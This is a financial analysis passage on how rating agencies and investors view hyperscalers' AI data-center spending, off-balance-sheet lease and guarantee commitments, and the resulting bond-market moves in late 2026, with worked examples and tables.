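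Both agencies have had to raise their forecasts quickly. In January, Moody's expected the same six companies to spend $500 billion on data centers in 2026 and $600 billion in 2027, as Capacity (2026) reported. Earlier in 2026, S&P predicted that the five hyperscalers' spending would reach $1 trillion by 2029, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. By December it thought that they and SpaceX could spend more than $1.4 trillion in 2027 alone. S&P also raised its estimate for 2025 to 2030 from more than $7 trillion in early September to more than $8 trillion three months later. Agencies base ratings partly on such forecasts, so if they underestimate spending, they may also underestimate borrowing.

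DBRS takes a calmer view. It expects strong demand to support data center construction through 2027, according to a 4 December summary of its outlook (Steinbauer, 2026, *Morningstar DBRS*). It does not think overcapacity, power shortages or stricter regulation will materially change its forecasts for that year. But it expects high spending to hold back free cash flow and, if earnings grow too slowly, to weaken the companies' credit measures over time.

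DBRS expects hyperscalers to sell $220 billion to $300 billion of bonds in 2027, far less than Goldman's forecast of $440 billion. DBRS compares its forecast with $175 billion of technology bonds sold in the United States this year, so it may be counting only the US market. In that case, it expects an increase of roughly 26% to 71%. But the five companies had already sold about $300 billion of bonds in all currencies by early November 2026. If the forecast covers all currencies, DBRS expects little or no growth, which would leave much less reason to worry about the supply of new bonds.

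### Who would lose money

The agencies mostly expect the damage to fall on companies and lenders other than the strongest hyperscalers. Moody's said on 30 November that most hyperscalers could cope with more debt, but that banks, private credit funds and other investors that finance data centers would increasingly bear the risk. Moody's had already titled its August report *Core resilience and strong growth prospects temper AI capex pressures on hyperscalers* (2026).

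DBRS sees a widening gap between the hyperscalers and neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out computing power for AI. Neoclouds depend more on outside money, often have only a few large customers, and use their chips as collateral. If demand falls, a neocloud could lose a major customer just as its collateral loses value.

| Agency and date | Spending and cash flow | Main worry | Ratings |
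|---|---|---|---|
| S&P, early December | Over $1.4tn in 2027 at six companies; negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 | AI profits fall short; financing becomes more complex | Cut Oracle in July; changed Meta's outlook to negative in October |
| Moody's, 30 November | Over $1tn in 2027 at five hyperscalers and CoreWeave; 2026 spending exceeds cash flow | Commitments outside reported debt; risk passes to lenders | Most hyperscalers can carry more debt |
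| DBRS, 4 December | Spending stays high and holds back free cash flow | Smaller AI companies that rely on outside funding | The largest companies can absorb the pressure |

### How a data-center lease stays off the balance sheet

Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana shows how a company can promise large payments without recording a debt. A venture that Meta owns jointly with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital raised $27.3 billion of debt to build it, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). Meta agreed to rent the buildings for four years from 2029 for about $12.3 billion, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total.

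Signing the lease did not add this rent to Meta's debt. Under US accounting rules, a company discloses a signed lease in the notes to its accounts but records a liability only when the lease begins.

In 2029, Meta will have to record the value at that time of the rent it has committed to pay. If it pays about $3.08 billion at the end of each year, and discounts those payments at 5% a year, the liability is:

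3.08/1.05 + 3.08/1.05² + 3.08/1.05³ + 3.08/1.05⁴ ≈ $10.9 billion

This covers only the first four years unless Meta is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a probability above 70%. At the same rent, the liability for the full 20 years would be about $38 billion.

Meta can leave after four years, so the venture's lenders needed some protection. Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if it leaves and the data center is then worth less than an agreed amount:

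payment = agreed amount − market value

The agreed amount starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. Suppose it has fallen to $24 billion when Meta leaves, and the data center is worth only $15 billion. Meta then owes the venture the $9 billion difference. If the data center is worth $26 billion, Meta owes nothing.

A payment is due only if Meta leaves and the data center loses value. A collapse in demand for AI computing could cause both, because Meta would have less reason to renew and other companies would pay less for the building.

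Meta has to record an expected payment under the guarantee only if the payment is probable. Suppose Meta has a 60% chance of renewing the lease. Renewal is not reasonably certain, so Meta leaves the later rent out of its lease liability. The chance of leaving is only 40%, so a payment under the guarantee is not probable either. Meta therefore records neither, even though it must either renew and pay more rent or leave and risk paying under the guarantee. At the end of 2025, Meta recorded no liability for the guarantee because it judged that a payment was not probable.

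S&P and Moody's can calculate a company's debt differently from its accounts, but they disagree about this guarantee. S&P valued it at zero in October 2025 because an outside appraisal put the data center's value well above the guaranteed amount. Moody's said in February that it might count the likely payments as debt. Its analyst David Gonzales told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounts but found it especially hard to judge whether the venture belonged on Meta's balance sheet.

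S&P's view is reasonable as long as the data center keeps its appraised value. But a bust would lower that value just when Meta might want to leave, so today's appraisal is a poor guide to the worst case. The venture had also hired S&P to analyse the deal, which gave the agency a commercial interest in it. S&P has said it will keep monitoring the guarantee and could start counting it as debt.

### How large the commitments are

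Moody's estimates that the five hyperscalers have about $2.8 trillion of commitments outside their balance sheets, up from $350 billion in 2023. All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026) reported the breakdown in September:

| Commitment | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center leases that have not begun | $662bn | Over $1tn |
| Contracts to buy goods or services | $528bn | $1.57tn |
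| Guarantees | $51bn | $137bn |
| Total | $1.24tn | About $2.8tn |

More than half of the total is purchase contracts, which differ from loans because the company has not yet received the goods or services. Some of this money will pay for chips and equipment already included in capital spending forecasts, so adding the two figures would count it twice. Moody's points out that not every commitment will result in a cash payment.

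The leases are closer to debt, and Moody's will add each one to its measure of the company's debt when the lease begins. That measure totaled about $770 billion for the five companies in the middle of the year. If the companies pay $1 trillion of rent evenly over 15 years, the present value of the leases is about $690 billion at a discount rate of 5%. Adding that amount would nearly double the companies' debt, even if they sold no new bonds. The increase would be gradual because the leases begin in different years.

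*AI Credit*, a report by the rating agency KBRA, calls the growth in off-balance-sheet commitments "an increasingly important credit consideration". Even Microsoft, the hyperscaler with the highest credit rating, relies heavily on leases. Its lease commitments rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one fiscal year, according to 9fin, a financial news service.

Other institutions give larger totals, mainly because they cover more companies or include existing debt. Morgan Stanley counted more than $3.1 trillion of commitments at the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom, according to 金融界's *大摩：AI相关表外承诺规模突破3万亿美元* (2026). The hyperscalers accounted for more than $2.7 trillion of that, about three years of their current operating cash flow. Alphabet had the most, at $890 billion, largely in purchase commitments.

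The Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion at the same seven companies. Lichtenberg reported that this total includes take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay even if it does not use what it ordered. The total is also the maximum the companies might owe, and it counts payments due many years from now in full rather than at their value today.

The Bank of England's estimate of just over $4 trillion covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026). It includes debt the companies have already taken on. EconoTimes stressed in *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) that the estimate measures possible exposure, not losses.

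| Estimate | Companies | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's, $2.8tn | Five hyperscalers | Leases not yet begun, purchase contracts and guarantees |
| Federal Reserve, over $3tn | Five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom | Leases not yet begun, take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees |
| Morgan Stanley, over $3.1tn | Five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom | Leases, guarantees and other financial support |
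| Bank of England, just over $4tn | Five hyperscalers and SpaceX | Existing debt, leases, purchase contracts, guarantees and backup facilities |

Moody's figures for debt and commitments add up to about $3.6 trillion, so existing debt accounts for most of the difference between Moody's $2.8 trillion and the Bank of England's total. SpaceX and the backup facilities may account for the rest.

In June, JPMorgan forecast that hyperscalers would spend $5.5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030 and finance about $4.1 trillion of it with debt, according to 金融界's *摩根大通预计到2030年 AI基础设施建设总花费将达5.5万亿美元* (2026). The debt figure is a forecast of future borrowing, unlike the similar-looking figure for signed contracts. JPMorgan expected investment-grade bonds to supply $2.1 trillion over five years, or about $420 billion a year, which is close to Goldman's forecast for 2027.

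### Why S&P could see more hidden debt without changing a rating

On 19 October, Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said it was "safe to assume" that there was more debt than S&P could see. Jones (2026) reported in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* that Habib was concerned about hyperscalers that in effect guarantee large data-center projects or smaller AI companies. S&P can miss such an obligation if the hyperscaler does not report it and S&P does not rate the deal. Habib did not estimate the amount or name any company (EconoTimes, *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure*, 2026).

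Even so, Habib saw no need to change ratings. The strongest hyperscalers earn so much that a large hidden debt might make little difference. Suppose S&P discovered an extra $50 billion of debt at each of two invented companies:

| | Yearly EBITDA | Known debt | Debt ÷ EBITDA | With $50bn more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong company | $200bn | $100bn | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Weaker company | $40bn | $140bn | 3.5 | 4.75 |

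The strong company could still repay its debt from less than a year's earnings, but the weaker one would be well above the ratio of 3.5 that Fitch gave as a limit for Oracle.

A hidden guarantee also costs less, on average, than a hidden loan of the same size, because the hyperscaler pays only if something goes wrong. If a $20 billion guarantee has a 10% chance of leading to a $5 billion payment, the expected cost is $500 million. This argument is weaker for a company with many guarantees, because one AI bust could trigger several at once.

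Habib also said that S&P's ratings take a longer view than market prices do, and that the recent fall in AI-linked bonds did not reveal a "major disconnect" between the two. That longer view explains why S&P need not react to every price move, but the hidden debt could still be large, and S&P cannot fully allow for an obligation whose size it does not know. At the end of October, less than two weeks after Habib spoke, S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative.

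### What could lead to a downgrade

Habib thought the biggest risk to the hyperscalers' ratings was that the profits they expect from AI might not appear. S&P could change its view if the spending no longer looked sustainable, either because the companies kept raising it or because competition became too intense. S&P also lists falling token prices as a risk. Many AI companies charge customers by the token, a small piece of text, so a price cut lowers revenue unless customers use the service more.

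This happened to Oracle even though it was still paying its debts. S&P gave it a negative outlook in July 2025 because of its AI spending, and cut its rating to BBB- a year later. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, S&P admitted that it had underestimated how much investment Oracle's AI business would need. Oracle expected capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion in one fiscal year.

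S&P had also changed its view of Oracle's business itself. It had given Oracle a higher rating because companies pay for its software year after year and rarely leave. The AI business requires a large upfront investment that Oracle earns back only over long contracts, so Oracle can become a riskier borrower even while it wins many new customers.

Fitch still rates Oracle one step higher than S&P does, so the agencies can disagree about a company's rating even when they have the same worry.

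For the stronger companies, a downgrade would more likely follow several years of spending that outpaced earnings. Moody's warned on 30 November that debt ratios would rise if cash flow kept lagging investment. It said higher financing costs might then slow spending, especially at companies with less room to borrow. If Moody's decided to count guarantees as debt, that would also matter most for Oracle. IFR thought the change was unlikely to threaten the ratings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft in the near term.

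### Whether they expect more volatile bond markets

Alexandre Birry, S&P's global head of credit research, said that "volatility will remain a feature in 2027," according to EconoTimes. His statement is close to Fitch's warning but weaker, since volatility can continue without increasing.

S&P and Fitch also seem to differ on supply. S&P expects global bond issuance to grow by only 2.7% in 2027, and thinks investors will have enough money to meet borrowers' needs, including those of AI companies. Technology bond issuance could still rise sharply even if the total grows slowly. But S&P warns that credit spreads are unusually narrow and could widen enough to raise borrowing costs even if government yields fall. This fits Fitch's warning if Fitch meant volatility in spreads.

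In its 10 November outlook, Moody's predicted pressure from investors increasingly asking whether revenue and productivity gains justified the spending on AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Credit Conditions Across The World May Weaken In 2027* (2026). This is closer to the fear of an AI bust that Fitch expressed in July and October than to its November warning about borrowing. Moody's, S&P and Fitch all expect high financing costs to hurt weaker borrowers more.

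DBRS suggests one reason volatility might stay limited. If borrowing became less attractive, the hyperscalers could spend their cash or sell shares instead, which would reduce the supply of new bonds when prices were already falling. But they have less freedom to cut spending, because they have signed leases and purchase contracts that run for years, and in a bust they might have to keep raising money for data centers they no longer wanted.

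Off-balance-sheet commitments could also make prices more volatile because investors may not know who would bear the losses. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that this lack of information could worsen sell-offs, according to Lichtenberg. For example, if a data-center developer defaulted, investors might sell the bonds of several hyperscalers until they learned which one had guaranteed its debt. Such effects were still modest in late November. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) linked repeated swings in expectations about AI companies' earnings to market volatility but found that little of that volatility had spread from one market to another.

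## How did investors and commentators respond?

No investor, bank or official mentioned Fitch's warning of 17 November 2026 in any widely reported comment, and no journalist reported that it moved bond prices. Many people discussed AI debt in the same weeks without mentioning Fitch. Most expected the largest technology companies to repay their bonds, but they disagreed about how much the companies really owe and how dependable their future earnings are.

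The warning gave investors little reason to trade. It didn't change any ratings, so no funds were forced to sell, and banks had already published similar views. Early in November, Goldman credit strategist Amanda Lynam wrote that spreads were clearly more likely to widen than narrow before early December, according to 华尔街见闻. Risk.net published Baird-Remba's article on hyperscaler debt and Treasury yields on the day of the warning, but the article was probably not a response to it. It appeared at 4:30 a.m. London time, and a feature that gathers experts' views takes more than a few hours to write.

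### Markets after 17 November

On 20 November US shares fell sharply, leaving all three main indices in a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. Xinhua attributed the fall to worries about AI profits, regulation and interest rates, the same reasons it gave for the fall of 5 November.

Investment-grade bonds barely followed. The 11-point rise in average spreads by late November lowered the price of the average bond by only about 0.7%.

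Lynam had expected the average spread to rise slightly above its March peak of 93 points. On 30 November, Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, put it in the high 70s in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). That would make Goldman's forecast look wrong, but Brill's figures seem to be about a month old. His total of $229 billion for hyperscaler bonds sold in 2026 matches Goldman's total without the $67 billion run of deals that began on 29 October. He also writes that Microsoft has not borrowed this year, although it sold $25 billion of bonds on 29 October. If spreads rose by 11 points from the high 70s, they ended November at about 89, still below the March peak.

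The hyperscalers' own bonds did worse than the market. By early December, about 60% of the bonds they had sold in 2026 had lost money for buyers, according to 中财网's *AI巨头2027年大幅减发美债 债券投资者迎来重要转机* (2026). Their average return, including interest, was −1.8%, and their spreads had widened by an average of 23 basis points. 中财网 did not name the source of these figures or show how much of the loss came after 17 November.

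On 1 December, Amazon sold $13 billion of convertible bonds, its first since two issues during the dotcom boom, in 1999 and 2000. Holders of convertible bonds earn interest and can exchange the bonds for shares at a fixed price. For Amazon's bonds, that price is about $341 a share, 30% above the day's closing price, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. Buyers accepted interest of only 0.75% a year because they can gain from converting if the shares rise above that price.

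Amazon's borrowing costs about 4.5% a year, rather than 0.75%, if hedging against shareholder dilution counts as a borrowing cost. Amazon plans to spend about $1.39 billion of the proceeds on contracts that limit the dilution, which leaves $11.61 billion. It pays $97.5 million a year in interest and must repay the full $13 billion in January 2030.

Orders covered Amazon's whole convertible bond sale, so the company still had easy access to money two weeks after Fitch's warning. But it had told bankers in July that it did not plan to borrow again in 2026, according to 金融界's *亚马逊拟发行130亿美元可转债，为互联网泡沫以来首次* (2026). It then sold £4.25 billion of bonds in September and arranged a loan facility of up to $80 billion, secured by its servers, before selling the convertibles. These deals added no ordinary dollar bonds to a market that had struggled with Amazon's July sale. However, investors who took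 the July statement to cover all borrowing have less reason to believe Amazon's next statement about its borrowing plans.

Some banks expect the hyperscalers to use the dollar bond market less in 2027. 中财网 reported that Citi expected their dollar bond sales to fall by more than 10% and Barclays expected overall supply to fall by 12.3%. Bank of America, which also counts loans and short-term commercial paper, forecast a fall of nearly 20%. Goldman expected the hyperscalers' bond sales in all currencies to rise to $440 billion.

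A shift to other currencies explains only part of this disagreement. The Goldman trader Jeffrey Papai assumed that dollar bonds would make up about 80% of sales in 2026 and 70% in 2027. At those shares, Goldman's figures imply that dollar bond sales would rise from about $237 billion to $308 billion. Citi and Goldman could both be right only if the dollar share fell below half.

### Brill's case that earnings can carry the debt

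Brill calculates that the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, and their yearly EBITDA by $323 billion. That is about $1.13 of new debt for each extra dollar of yearly EBITDA. Fitch's limit for Oracle is 3.5 times EBITDA, so borrowing more at this ratio would not bring the group as a whole close to that limit.

According to Brill, EBITDA is forecast to grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would multiply it by about 2.2. Invesco expects the companies' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, which would let them borrow less from 2028. The 2027 shortfall is less than half of the $440 billion of bonds that Goldman expects them to sell that year. If both forecasts are right, much of the borrowing would go to reserves, dividends or other uses, and the companies could cut some of it if lenders demanded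 too much.

One weakness of the comparison is that EBITDA leaves out the cost of replacing equipment. If a company spends $30 billion on chips that last five years, EBITDA omits a cost of $6 billion a year. Earnings and spare cash can diverge widely. In the year to September, Amazon's cash flow from operations rose by 29%, but its free cash flow was −$42.4 billion. Combined figures can also hide a weak company, since Oracle cannot use Microsoft's earnings to repay its debt.

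Invesco manages portfolios that may hold these companies' bonds, so it benefits if other investors feel confident about them. But Brill, the most reassuring of these commentators, also writes that Invesco is keeping cash ready to buy "as the market continues to cheapen", which means Brill expects bond prices to fall further and hopes to profit from the decline.

### Gensler and Burry on what the accounts leave out

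Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, thinks AI is already in a bubble. Xinhua reported on 22 November that he considered the industry's off-balance-sheet and circular financing too complex for outsiders to judge the risk. He thought the damage could match that of the dotcom crash if the boom ended.

Financing is circular when a supplier gives money to a customer who spends it on the supplier's products. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in the AI company Anthropic, which has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, according to Yicai. Part of Amazon's future revenue could therefore be its own money returning. That would weaken Brill's argument, because some of the earnings growth meant to support the debt would depend on hyperscalers continuing to finance their customers.

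This does not make the whole contract circular. If Anthropic pays most of the $100 billion with revenue from its own customers, Amazon's revenue from the contract is as real as any other. But bondholders cannot tell from Amazon's accounts where a customer's money came from.

Other arrangements link several companies. Yicai described one in which a startup, Fluidstack, rents computing power from data centers run by TeraWulf to serve AI customers. Alphabet backs part of Fluidstack's rent and owns shares in TeraWulf. If those customers stopped paying, Alphabet might have to cover the rent just as its TeraWulf shares lost value. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund warned that such links could quickly spread one company's lost profits to the rest of the industry.

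Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, is more worried about commitments that don't appear on balance sheets. According to Xinhua, he warned that the leading cloud companies have roughly $3 trillion of these, which could quickly turn into real liabilities if money became scarce. JPMorgan's November estimate for a group of leading AI companies was higher, at $4.49 trillion, compared with $758 billion of long-term debt and lease liabilities on their balance sheets. If a tenth of those commitments became debt, it would add about $449 billion, more than all the debt in Brill's comparison.

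Burry's warning needs some qualification. Scarce money makes rent harder to finance, but it does not make a lease start earlier or cost more. Also, many of the commitments are for chips and buildings that should earn revenue. Xinhua reported that Burry expected the commitments to hurt the companies' revenue, but rent and purchases are costs, so they would reduce profit and cash first.

Gensler and Brill agree more than their tone suggests. Gensler thinks large technology companies have the money to survive a correction and smaller, heavily indebted cloud companies would suffer most. In Xinhua's reporting, neither Gensler nor Burry predicts that a hyperscaler will default.

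### Do strong earnings protect bondholders from price swings?

Strong earnings protect bondholders well against default but only partly against price swings, because default risk explains only a small part of a strong company's credit spread. Suppose that a hyperscaler has a 0.1% chance of defaulting in any year, and that its lenders would recover 40% of their money. Then:

expected loss = 0.1% × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06% a year

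That is 6 basis points. If the company's bonds trade at a spread of 100 basis points, the other 94 pay investors for uncertainty, the difficulty of selling the bonds and the amount of debt they have to absorb. Higher earnings can shrink the 6 points but do little to stop a surge in new bonds from moving the other 94.

The losses on bonds sold in 2026 fit this explanation. Most of these bonds lost money even though no hyperscaler defaulted. A 23-basis-point rise in the spread lowers the price of a bond with a duration of 8.4 by about 1.9%. Rising government yields added to the losses, and interest payments offset part of them.

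In July, the hyperscalers' short-term borrowing costs were steady while the premium on their long-term bonds rose, according to 后 (2026), in *测试市场极限！美国6家超大型AI企业今年狂发2400亿美元债券，为何遇冷*. John Lloyd of Janus Henderson concluded that investors trusted the companies to pay in the near future but doubted that AI would earn enough in the long run. Pramod Atluri of Capital Group gave a reason for such doubts, saying that technology changes too fast for anyone to tell what the industry will look like in ten years.

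Long-term bonds can lose substantial value even if the issuer doesn't default. The yield on a 30-year bond from SpaceX, which is not one of the usual five hyperscalers, rose from 6.7% to 7.3% in just over two weeks last summer. That lowered the bond's price by about 7%, more than a year's interest. A fund may have to sell at the lower price if its savers want their money back the next month.

Falling Treasury yields normally offset part of such losses. Campe Goodman of Wellington Management said this protection had weakened because the war in the Middle East and the AI boom were both supply shocks. Such shocks tend to push growth and inflation in opposite directions, which makes interest rates and spreads more likely to rise together. If both rise by 25 basis points, a bond with a duration of 8.4 loses about 4.2%, regardless of its issuer's earnings.

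Earnings still prevent the largest falls. Shares lost about 10% of their value in November, while the average investment-grade bondholder lost less than 1% from wider spreads. The gap between these losses would have been much smaller if investors had seriously doubted that the big borrowers could pay.

High yields also help, if investors have time to collect the interest. If a bond yields 6% and has a duration of 6.4, its yield can rise by about 0.9 percentage points over a year before the fall in price wipes out the interest. Brill thinks yields near the top of their ten-year range are still drawing buyers to investment-grade bonds. But interest builds up slowly, so it does little to offset the losses of someone who has to sell after a bad week.

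### What lenders and investors changed

Lenders to AI projects have begun to ask for stronger terms. Brill lists more collateral, better protection in leases, and a preference for finished data centers over ones still under construction. Lenders also want borrowers to repay part of the loan each year, because chips lose value quickly. Suppose that a company borrows $10 billion against $12 billion of chips that lose a quarter of their value every year:

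| | Value of the chips | Loan repaid at the end | Loan repaid evenly over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $12.0bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| After one year | $9.0bn | $10bn | $8bn |
| After two years | $6.8bn | $10bn | $6bn |
| After three years | $5.1bn | $10bn | $4bn |

The chips cover the second loan throughout, but they are worth less than the first one after a single year.

Reuters reported that some banks had grown warier of AI projects, but Amazon could still arrange its facility of up to $80 billion. The facility's lenders have a claim on Amazon itself as well as on its servers, while a project loan depends more on one data center. The collateral makes Amazon's loan safer for those lenders but would leave its ordinary bondholders with a weaker claim on the servers in a default.

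Bond investors moved towards shorter maturities. In July, Amazon's five-year bonds drew about 20% more orders than its thirty-year bonds, bankers and investors said. Mariya Entina of the investment firm DoubleLine said that buyers of thirty-year debt usually wanted a very stable business with a clear return on its investment, and that DoubleLine preferred to take risks over shorter periods. Goodman had also moved Wellington into shorter maturities than it held a year earlier.

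Other investors kept money back. Travis King of Voya Investment Management said investors wanted room for the next deal because they knew more AI bonds were coming.

More investors also bought protection against default. Trading in credit default swaps had declined for almost 15 years, but Papai expected it to grow by about 15% in both 2025 and 2026, 华尔街见闻 reported in September. Some people asking for prices had last traded swaps before the 2008 crisis. By October, swap prices implied a 16% chance that SpaceX would default within five years, according to 金融界's *近5000亿美元新债压顶，科技巨头AI基建融资引发违约担忧* (2026).

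Investors can buy credit default swaps without expecting a default. When a company's spread widens, swaps already bought on its debt gain value, which offsets some of the loss on its bonds. A five-year swap is an imperfect match for longer bonds. Its spread duration is roughly 4.4, so an investor needs nearly $2 of protection to offset the price moves of $1 of bonds with a duration of 8.4, even if both spreads move equally.

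Goldman's strategists advised investors to accept more default risk. By early November they had dropped their preference for investment-grade bonds over junk, and within investment grade they favoured BBB bonds over those rated A or AA. AI companies make up more than a third of the AA index, so investors who buy BBB bonds from other industries lend to weaker borrowers but avoid much of the new supply.
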